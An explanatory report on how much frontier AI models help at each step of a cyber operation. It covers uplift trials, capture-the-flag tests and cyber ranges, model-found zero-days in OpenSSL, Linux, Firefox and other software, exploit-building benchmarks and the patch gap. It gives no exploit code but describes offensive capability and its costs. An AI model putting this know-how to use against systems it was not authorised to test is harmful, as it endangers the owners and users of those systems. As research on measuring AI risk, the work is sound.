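# How much frontier AI models help with the steps of a cyber operation

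## What are the steps of a cyber operation, and what does it mean for a model to help with one?

A cyber operation is a planned series of steps for getting into someone else's computer systems and using that access, for example to steal data or shut down a service. Criminals and governments run cyber operations, and so do security professionals, who carry out penetration tests, attacks authorised by the system's owner to find and report weaknesses. Much of the work is reading and writing code and interpreting a machine's output. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have become good at all of this. Many now work as agents, running tools and taking many steps towards a goal by themselves. How much they help depends on the part of the operation and on whether the user is a beginner or a professional.

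### The steps

A cyber operation has six steps. The first is reconnaissance, which means learning about the target, such as which machines it has, what software they run and who works there. Second, the attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. Third, the attacker builds an exploit, working code or input that uses the vulnerability to produce a real effect. The fourth step is first entry, when the attacker gains control of something inside the target, often a single unimportant machine. Fifth, the attacker moves through the network towards more valuable machines and accounts. The sixth step is reaching the goal, for instance copying the data out or shutting the service down.

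Real operations skip and repeat steps. An attacker who talks an employee into giving up a password may not need an exploit. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of human testers working with and without a model, describes how a newly found password or service can open paths that nobody had planned.

Researchers also divide the sequence differently. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages, while MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour, groups that behaviour under fourteen broad aims, each with many specific methods. Yu and colleagues, whose survey respondents reported using models across the whole workflow, count six activities in a penetration test. A criminal can mostly ignore two of them, verifying the results and writing them up.

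The main reason for separating the steps is that some are harder than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for the bottlenecks, the stages that have historically required the most time or skill from attackers. Helping with a bottleneck can improve an attacker's chances much more than helping with an easy step. Suppose that, once the attacker reaches them, five of the six steps each succeed 90% of the time and the remaining step succeeds 10% of the time. The chances multiply, so the whole operation succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain to succeed raises this to just under 7%, while a model that raises the hard step's success rate to 50% raises it to about 30%.

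### Zero-days, n-days and cryptography

A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to the people who could fix it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix but is still present on some systems. A zero-day can become an n-day after its discoverer reports it and the software's maker publishes an update.

Zero-days and n-days require different work from an attacker. Finding a zero-day can take months of expert research, according to earlier work that Rodriguez and colleagues cite. An n-day is already known, but the attacker still has to build an exploit and locate machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Evidence that a model can exploit published flaws therefore doesn't show that it can find new ones. Prompt updating protects against n-days, but not against flaws for which no update exists.

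Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving it genuine, is used across the steps of an operation and is not a separate step. Programs rely on it to check passwords and to confirm that an update comes from its maker. A mistake in the code that carries out a cryptographic algorithm is an implementation flaw, and finding one is vulnerability research that requires specialist knowledge. A weakness in the algorithm's mathematics has a wider effect because every program that uses the algorithm shares it.

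Evaluators tend to test cryptography as a separate skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside web penetration and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished form). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, gives bypassing cryptographic checks as an example of the skills it looks for in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

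### What counts as help

Uplift is the improvement in what a person or group can achieve with a model, compared with the same people without it. When the outcome is success or failure at a task, it is a subtraction:

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

People can't attempt the same task twice without learning from the first attempt, so researchers randomly assign them to two groups, one with AI access and one without, and compare the groups' average performance. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. The paper calls the term "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI access does not improve performance.

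A model can help attackers in ways other than raising their success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) add target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better defended victims. They asked nine security experts to estimate values for one attack scenario. The estimates varied far more for quantities, such as how many people would attempt the attack, than for the chance that a step succeeds.

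People often confuse three quantities: what a model does alone, what a person does with it, and what an attacker gains from it beyond what existing tools already offer.

A model's score when working alone can understate or overstate what people will achieve with its help. When Yu and colleagues ran a model by itself against a test network, it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine, though some people with the same model's help obtained findings there. The research organisation RAND found the reverse. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without the AI models of 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges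 in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The later test used both a newer model and an agent in place of a chatbot, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more.

The same confusion appears in careful work. Liu and colleagues distinguish "uplift" risk, where AI assists a human attacker, from "autonomy" risk, where AI runs the attack. They then gauge uplift by having agents solve puzzles by themselves. This may be a reasonable stand-in, but no person takes part, so it doesn't measure how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it.

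Beginners were attacking systems long before language models, using code that more skilled people had written. A study that allows its control group only a search engine will therefore report a larger gain from a model than one that allows existing attack software or last year's model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said, "It's always relative to something." *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the related idea of marginal risk, which is how far a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. The choice of comparison matters because AI developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company does this, each release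 can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

In an invented example comparing the three quantities, a model working alone solves 80 of 100 security tasks. An expert and a novice each attempt comparable sets of tasks with and without the model.

| Who | Solved without the new model | Solved with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85 | 88 | 3 |
| Novice | 5 | 50 | 45 |
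| Novice who already has an older, free model | 42 | 50 | 8 |

The model's score of 80 does not predict any of these differences. The expert could already do most of what the model can, so the expert's count barely rises with its help, though the count would not show a large saving in time. The novice gains a great deal but still scores well below the model alone, perhaps because they give up early or fail to recognise a correct answer. If the novice could have made most of that gain with an older model, the new release adds only 8.

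Real results do not reliably follow this pattern. On the easiest challenge in the RAND trial, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. By contrast, in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained substantially and less skilled ones had weaker outcomes, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), which reported on 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, a novice who cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one may well get less out of a model than an expert.

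### Five kinds of evidence

The cheapest and most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that a contestant solves by recovering a hidden string. CTFs are good for tracking progress on particular skills because a computer can check the answers and researchers can run every new model on the same set. But unlike a real target, a CTF is guaranteed to have a solution. Yu and colleagues point out that people doing an open-ended penetration test must also choose which leads to pursue, judge whether the evidence supports a finding, and stay within the systems they have permission to attack. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) calls the format useful but "only a narrow slice of real offensive work".

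CTFs have two further problems. A model may have seen a published challenge and its solution during training, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished ones. CTFs also become less useful as models improve. After the April 2026 results, Sperisen and colleagues judged that CTFs may be close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly every challenge and the scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

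Tests on known vulnerabilities use n-days in real programs instead of puzzles. Peters planned to add two collections of these tests, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to get beyond competition tasks. Success on them shows that a model can handle large, untidy code not written as an exercise, but not that it could have found the flaw first. Here too, the model may have read about the flaw in training.

To study a whole attack, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network in which someone can attempt many steps in sequence without harming anyone. The US standards agency NIST defines ranges as interactive representations of an organisation's network, systems and tools, a definition repeated in *ARCeR* (2025), a paper on building ranges automatically. Researchers can use a range to find failures that don't show up in separate puzzles, such as losing track of a plan after several hours. They can also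 give partial credit, though the share of steps completed can overstate how much of the work was done. In the best run described in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the model completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for roughly 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated an expert would need (43%).

Most ranges are also easier to attack than real networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model, made by Anthropic, would succeed against a well-defended network. Range scores also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the model is allowed to use. In AISI's experiments, raising the limit from 10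 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

Researchers can also have a model search for flaws in programs or systems in actual use, rather than in an artificial setting, and those responsible for them can confirm what it finds. This is the most direct evidence of whether a model can find zero-days. However, there is no answer key, so researchers can count the flaws the model found but not those it missed. A confirmed flaw may also need much more work before it becomes a working exploit. It can also be hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model. When AISI used models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, the methods that involved more human effort gave more conclusive results.

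Only controlled trials with people measure uplift directly. Aguirre and colleagues, working for AISI, gave AI tools to only half of their 157 participants, so a difference between the halves too large to be chance would come from the tools. But with about 78 people in each half and success rates around 30%, the difference would be uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points in either direction, and more once the researchers split participants by skill. A result that isn't statistically significant in a trial of this size could therefore reflect either no effect or a fairly large one.

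Trials have other weaknesses. The participants are stand-ins, since nobody can recruit actual attackers. Half of those with AI access in the RAND trial met refusals, so the result applies to models with their safeguards on, and someone using an unguarded model might do better. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about control groups secretly using AI, and about companies changing a model partway through a study. One who was preparing a cybersecurity trial saw a public model start refusing many more requests while the team was still designing the experiment. Trials are also slow. RAND's ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the results were published in May, when the models it tested were no longer the best available.

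### Where the human figures come from

Claims such as "as good as an expert" and "a task that takes a person ten hours" depend on a human baseline, the measured or estimated performance of people on the task given to the model. The best way to get one is to have skilled people do the task and record the results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also involved ten professionals in its tests, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten is a small sample, and a different ten might be noticeably faster or slower, but it at least shows how much the professionals differ from one another.

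Competition scoreboards are a free record of real people solving real challenges. The figure usually taken from them is the time of the first correct solution, which is the fastest result among all the contestants and often comes from a team dividing up the work. A typical expert working alone would take longer, so using these times understates the length of the tasks a model can complete. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used such times as its main anchor. Peters later agreed that they could be a significant reason why its results were so much lower than comparable ones for software engineering.

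Paying several specialists to spend days on each long task is expensive, so researchers mostly ask experts to estimate how long the work would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI timed people on just over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low. Only a few timings exist for AISI's six longest tasks, which now matter most for judging the best models. AISI also grades tasks by the experience they require, from apprentice tasks, for someone with less than a year in the field, to expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years.

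An estimate is weaker than a measurement because nothing has tested it. AISI has published two figures for how long its 32-step range would take a human: 20 hours in its account of the Mythos Preview tests and 14 in its research paper. Estimates also tend to be based on the assumption that the person finishes, but a timed attempt can end in failure. In the RAND trial, attempts at the harder challenges nearly always failed, even when technical participants had eight hours to work.

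If the experts overestimate the length of every task by the same factor, a model will seem to handle longer tasks than it can, but the measured pace of progress from one model to the next will still be correct. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the measured pace will also be too fast.

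## Can models find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software?

Models can find zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) in some of the most closely examined software, including the Linux operating system, the main web browsers and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A single such discovery was news in 2024, but by late 2026 AI companies were announcing them by the hundred. Almost all the counts come from companies that sell either the models or vulnerability searches, so it matters who else confirmed them. The most convincing confirmation is a fix from the software's maintainers, who gain nothing from agreeing that it had a flaw.

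### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

Big Sleep, an agent that Google built to look for vulnerabilities, found its first real one in the autumn of 2024. It was a flaw in the database program SQLite that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing is a form of automated testing that feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. About a year later, Google's public list of Big Sleep's finds had more than 70 entries, in SQLite and other common programs such as the video library FFmpeg and the download tool curl, according to *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. Irregular had also unintentionally found three previously unknown vulnerabilities while running models on realistic code, and it worked with the maintainers to fix all three.

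In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, says he had been auditing one part of the kernel himself and tried the model on the flaws he already knew about as a quick test of its ability. The new flaw was real, but according to Irregular only about one in fifty of the model's reports was. If each report took half an hour to check, an expert would spend about 25 hours to find one real flaw, which is not obviously better than having the expert look for it directly.

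DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated searching under more controlled conditions in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws by themselves, and the organisers planted flaws beforehand so they could count how many the systems missed. DARPA gives detection rates of 37% in the August 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* also supports the 86% figure, with 54 planted flaws found in 63 challenges, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* sets the same 54 against 70 known flaws, which is 77%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though maintainers found and patched one of them in parallel.

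DARPA's average cost of $152 per task can mislead because it counts every success by every team, including patches and reports on flaws that other teams also found. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw. Less than a quarter of the total went to language models.

No later result has an answer key like this one, so the figures for 2026 are only counts of what models found.

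### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all reported by one company, AISLE. According to AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, its staff chose the target and supervised the AI system, but the system found the vulnerabilities. Staff also reviewed the system's reports and patches before sending them to OpenSSL. For five of the twelve vulnerabilities, OpenSSL accepted a patch the system had proposed, after people at both AISLE and OpenSSL had reviewed it.

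The evidence that the twelve flaws were real is unusually good, because OpenSSL's own team decides which reports deserve a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, and it rejects many or fixes them quietly. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* (2026), the project's official list, names AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, as the finder of the most serious flaw and somebody else as the developer of the fix. The evidence about AI's part is weaker. The official records credit people and a company, and only AISLE, which has a product to promote, attributes the discoveries to its system. AISLE's research team also validated all twelve. The company's account doesn't name the underlying model, so the result is hard to compare with those of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

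OpenSSL rated one of the flaws high in severity, one moderate and ten low. High-severity flaws have historically turned up in OpenSSL less than once a year, by AISLE's count. A researcher at another firm, Metadust, independently reported the moderate flaw 33 days after AISLE did, according to the advisory carried by Openwall (2026).

### Anthropic's searches

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it announced that the model had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. Anthropic's security researchers ran the search. Tech Newsday's *Claude 4.6 exposes 500+ high-severity security flaws in open-source code* (2026) names three of the targets: Ghostscript (documents), OpenSC (smart cards) and CGIF (images). According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model had standard analysis tools but no specialised instructions,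 and a person validated each flaw.

SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the search covered only memory corruption, meaning errors in how a program handles the computer's memory. Ordinary tools can confirm many of these errors automatically, which keeps false reports down. The figure of 500 therefore covers only one class of flaw, which is often easy to confirm, and it counts validated flaws, not fixes.

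Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided a better outside check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 of the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 had reported, and that all of them were genuine. In the next version of Firefox, Mozilla fixed all the ones that were in the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages.

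That paper, published in April 2026, is mainly about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially released only to selected partners. In about a month of testing, the model found zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's researchers chose the programs and made the initial request. For almost all the flaws, nobody intervened after that until the checking began. Professional contractors then validated reports before maintainers saw them.

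Carlini and colleagues report the cost of whole searches, which is more informative than the cost of a single successful run. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old vulnerability that would have let an outsider crash a machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities these runs found by the time the paper appeared.

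Most of the other claims were impossible to check at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic was withholding the details of the rest. Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of some of the withheld reports and promised to release those reports within 135 days of telling the affected party. Outsiders can then use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had written a given report by April, but not that the report was correct.

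By 22 May there were fuller figures for open-source software, which The Decoder (2026) published from Anthropic's own chart:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the model produced | 23,019 |
| Candidates outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Candidates those firms confirmed as valid | 1,726 |
| Findings Anthropic reported after review | 467 |
| Findings sent without extra review, at maintainers' request | 1,129 |
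| Reports maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Flaws maintainers had patched | 97 |

The 97 patches amount to 0.4% of all the candidates, but 6% of the 1,596 that had been reported to maintainers. The low overall share does not show that most candidates were worthless, since roughly nine in ten of those reviewed were real. Most of the backlog was at Anthropic, where more than 21,000 candidates had not been through outside review.

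Anthropic used the reviewed cases to estimate that Mythos Preview had found close to 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones, but they may not, because Anthropic sends the bugs it considers most severe to reviewers first.

Human review of candidate vulnerabilities sped up over the summer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reports over 29,000 candidates from the company's latest models, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The reviewed share had risen from 8% to about 21%, but Anthropic still described its human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The new service offers free, regular scans to projects whose maintainers request them.

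Later that month, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported on a search of 25 projects. "Security issues" is a broader category than vulnerabilities and includes protections that had silently stopped working. Some of the findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five complete attacks built with an unreleased research model, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Anthropic's red team, the staff who test its models by attacking things with them, did the work over several months. A working attack is firmer confirmation than a written report because running it shows whether the software can be broken. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports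 that the Chrome attack needed four separate flaws, that the experiments took place in a research setting, and that nobody has confirmed any use of the attacks outside it.

### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which presented a first batch of Linux results in June, reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of potential issues in the kernel and produced 24 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The equivalent number of exploits in November was 948.

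OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the later result as a single run of an automated system that finds flaws, tests them and drafts patches. OpenAI chose the target. All 948 vulnerabilities allow local privilege escalation, meaning that someone who already has a limited account on a machine can take full control of it. They don't give an attacker that initial access.

According to *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the system identified 1,724 vulnerabilities and, for 948 of them, built an exploit that gave full control. The exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with the usual protections switched on, and a person checked every exploit and patch at the end. OpenNET says the models used were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously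 Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) attributes the work to GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million:

$$\frac{\$1{,}200{,}000}{948} \approx \$1{,}270 \text{ per validated flaw}$$

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI*, gives roughly $1,280, a small difference that comes from rounding the total. Which flaws are counted makes a much larger difference. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that share applies to the 948 flaws, about 316 were not strictly zero-days and around 632 were new.

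| What one counts | Number | Cost of the run divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities identified | 1,724 | $700 |
| Flaws with an exploit giving full control | 948 | $1,270 |
| The same, less the third already under discussion | 632 | $1,900 |
| Full-control exploits that also worked on a hardened contest version of Linux | 21 | $57,000 |

The last row is a little unfair, because OpenAI wasn't targeting that version in the run. It still shows how much "cost per flaw" can vary even when the arithmetic is correct.

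All of these figures leave out the cost of the engineers who built the system, any earlier runs that went badly, and the people who checked the exploits and patches. If, hypothetically, checking each flaw took an engineer one day at $800 a day, the cost per flaw would rise from $1,270 to about $2,070. That still excludes the maintainers' work in reviewing, correcting and distributing the patches, most of which OpenAI doesn't pay for.

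OpenAI says the model "generated patches" for the kernel flaws, but the headline of Fadilpašić's article is that it patched them. Each flaw remains on a machine until maintainers accept a patch and the machine's owner installs it. OpenAI says that maintainers are moving quickly.

The same week, OpenAI announced 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. It sent them to Mozilla with suggested fixes, and EconoTimes reports that Mozilla has begun distributing security updates. The updates are stronger evidence than OpenAI's count that the model found real vulnerabilities, though they don't show that all 81 are fixed.

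### What people and fuzzers had missed

Many of the flaws are old. Three of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities dated from 1998 to 2000, and one of those came from an earlier library that OpenSSL was built from. The oldest OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The best-known flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg was 16 years old.

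People had already searched these programs for bugs. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed software, and researchers have written papers on how to test libraries of its kind. Reviewers had audited OpenSSL for a quarter of a century. So the models are finding vulnerabilities that human reviewers and automated tests together miss. The searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg each cost less than $20,000.

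The age of a flaw doesn't tell us how hard it was to find. Perhaps no skilled person had looked at the code for years, or somebody found the flaw and kept quiet, as a criminal or an intelligence agency would. According to OpenAI's June account, one of its models identified a Firefox vulnerability that Mozilla fixed two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards prizes for demonstrating zero-days. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. The likely explanation is that several contestants had been relying on that flaw, which would mean that experts knew about it before Mozilla did. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* also reported in October 2026 that two security firms had independently found the same critical flaw in the web language PHP.

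Testimony from specialists suggests that models at least help them find more vulnerabilities faster. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher at Anthropic, on one type of remotely exploitable Linux vulnerability: "I have never found one of these in my life before." He found several with a model's help. Carlini is talking about his employer's product, but he is also admitting that it did something he had not managed, which people don't usually admit lightly.

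The security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the June work, estimated that a testing system its engineers built with a model in under a day would have taken at least several weeks to build by hand. This is an expert estimate, and nobody timed a manual build.

Contests allow a rough comparison between models and people. OpenNET compares its figure of $1,279 per Linux exploit with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit at two competitions, and concludes that the model was 16 to 55 times cheaper. But prizes don't measure what the work cost the winners. Google's kernelCTF contest, which supplied the hardened version of Linux, gives a better comparison. OpenAI's run produced 21 full-control exploits that worked on that version, while contestants had demonstrated 26 in all of 2026. Contestants could use models too, so their total doesn't show what people can do unaided.

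Human work on ordinary bug reports can be quite cheap. Between 2019 and January 2026, curl's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports, spent just over $90,000 on 81 genuine vulnerabilities. That is around $1,100 each, slightly less than OpenAI's figure for Linux. However, curl is a far smaller program than the Linux kernel, and the bounty did not pay people who searched and found nothing. It was also hard previously to buy a single search that produced 948 validated flaws.

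### How much do the counts mean?

One objection is that counting flaws is a poor way to measure their severity. Ten of the twelve OpenSSL flaws were low severity. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit from a flaw they found in the software that separates cloud customers on shared computers, though the flaw looks alarming.

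The objection is valid for any headline number, but the better sources have partly answered it. Contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. In the larger May sample, they confirmed 62% as high or critical. Both samples came from Anthropic's own queue, so they show that the model is good at rating the reports reviewers saw, but the unreviewed candidates remain uncertain. Minor flaws can also matter when combined, as they did in the four-part Chrome attack. A count of flaws can therefore overstate or understate the number of ways an attacker could get in.

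Companies choose which programs to search and which results to announce, and they probably wouldn't announce a search that found nothing. The reported successes may therefore come from code in which models find flaws especially easily. A commenter on AISLE's account repeated a claim that none of the twelve OpenSSL flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's own version of the library, and suggested that OpenSSL's code was in poor condition. If so, the state of the code partly explains AISLE's success.

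AISLE replies that it chose OpenSSL and curl because they are hard targets, and that their maintainers have every reason to be sceptical. This is a fair answer to the charge that it picked easy targets, but it doesn't include how many other projects AISLE searched without success. OpenAI's Linux run was selective in another way, because the system concentrated on about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. It would be a mistake to multiply the count of 948 by fourteen to estimate the total for the kernel, because the system picked the parts that looked most promising.

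Estimating how many flaws remain in the world's software requires an unselected sample of software, which doesn't exist. The lack of one matters less for assessing the threat from attackers, because they choose their targets too.

The published finds are also selected by type of flaw. Most are memory errors, partly because tools can tell a real one from an invented one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, studies logic bugs, where a program runs smoothly but breaks one of its own unwritten rules, for example about who may do what. These rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Confirming them is still the difficulty, because without a crash as evidence, somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do. The very low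 false-report rates for memory errors may not apply to logic bugs.

### False reports and the maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and a false report takes them nearly as much time to check as a true one. On 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL's announcement, Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, announced the end of curl's bug bounty. AISLE attributes this to a large number of poor AI-generated submissions. In July 2025, Stenberg had complained that about 20% of submissions were AI "slop" and that only 5% of that year's submissions were genuine vulnerabilities.

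If a fifth of the submissions were AI slop and a twentieth were genuine, the remaining three quarters were wrong but not obviously produced by AI. Some may have been AI work that was harder to recognise. But people also send hopeful reports to bounty programmes, and on these figures AI worsened an existing problem.

Curl is also one of the better examples of AI helping to find bugs. AISLE found three of the six vulnerabilities fixed in curl's January 2026 release, and its chief scientist's name appears on 24 accepted changes to the code. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, wrote that the project had fixed several hundred bugs thanks to a new generation of AI analysers. He was receiving some of the worst reports as well as some of the best, and the difference was mostly whether someone competent had checked the output before submitting it.

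OpenAI acknowledged in June that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives" and that these can add to maintainers' backlog. Trail of Bits engineers therefore reviewed every security issue by hand before passing it on. By June, the work had covered 19 projects and led to hundreds of issues and dozens of accepted patches. Anthropic is more positive and says maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" to receiving high-quality reports. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic and OpenAI filter what they send, at considerable expense, while outsiders hoping for a bounty have much less reason to.

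Filtering does not reduce the number of true reports, which has become a problem of its own. According to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, reported by TechSpot (2026), each kernel release fixed roughly 500 numbered vulnerabilities for several years. The number has since climbed to nearly 2,000, about twice OpenAI's 948, and TechSpot attributes the increase to AI. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also recently helped to find more than 1,000 critical flaws across major open-source projects.

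The Linux figures are the closest thing to an independent check on the trend, because they count repairs that maintainers made. They also show that maintainers can fix far more than they used to, at least on a project with as many contributors as Linux. It is harder to say whether the software is becoming safer. Chris Rohlf of Anthropic argues that finding and fixing flaws one at a time "scales poorly", because repairing even a critical one reveals nothing about how many are left. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) proposes using models to remove or close off code that a given system doesn't need, which makes flaws harder to reach without anyone having to find them first.

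## How far do models get in turning a known flaw into a working attack?

Finding a vulnerability often gives a person only a way to crash the program. Attackers usually want to read private files or run their own code, and to do that an exploit has to get past the layers of defences that modern browsers and operating systems have in case a flaw exists. Early in 2026, models rarely managed this on well-defended software. By the autumn, the best ones could do it for a large share of the known flaws researchers gave them, often within a day and for a few thousand dollars or less.

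### Why the step has needed specialists

Automated tools can trigger a flaw, but *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) calls turning it into an exploit "an entirely separate skill" that requires a deep understanding of the program's internals. Few people have that skill, and *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage as historically the tightest bottleneck in attacks that use n-days, or publicly known flaws. Google will pay $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, even if the flaw is already public.

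Models used to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox, at a cost of about $4,000. Two succeeded, and those exploits worked only in Anthropic's test environment. Later that year, OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel produced exploits for 55% of the flaws it identified. The software and tooling differed, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

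### The days between a fix and its installation

A published fix gives attackers a strong clue to the flaw before everyone has installed it. Security researchers call this period the patch gap.

The gap can begin before users can install the fix. Firefox's developers, for example, publish changes to its code before they release the version containing them. For the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. Installation then adds more time. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of those computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider both examples fast. Many businesses take weeks or months, and medical devices and industrial equipment can take longer because their owners can rarely switch them off.

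These delays were tolerable when building an exploit took an expert several weeks. If it takes a day, attackers can strike while most users are still unprotected.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with a flaw that somebody else has found. Lee and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University, collected 41 V8 flaws reported since 2024. For each one, they give the model a short description, the source code containing the flaw, and the official fix. V8's normal defences stay on. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money or hours because AI services differ so much in price and speed.

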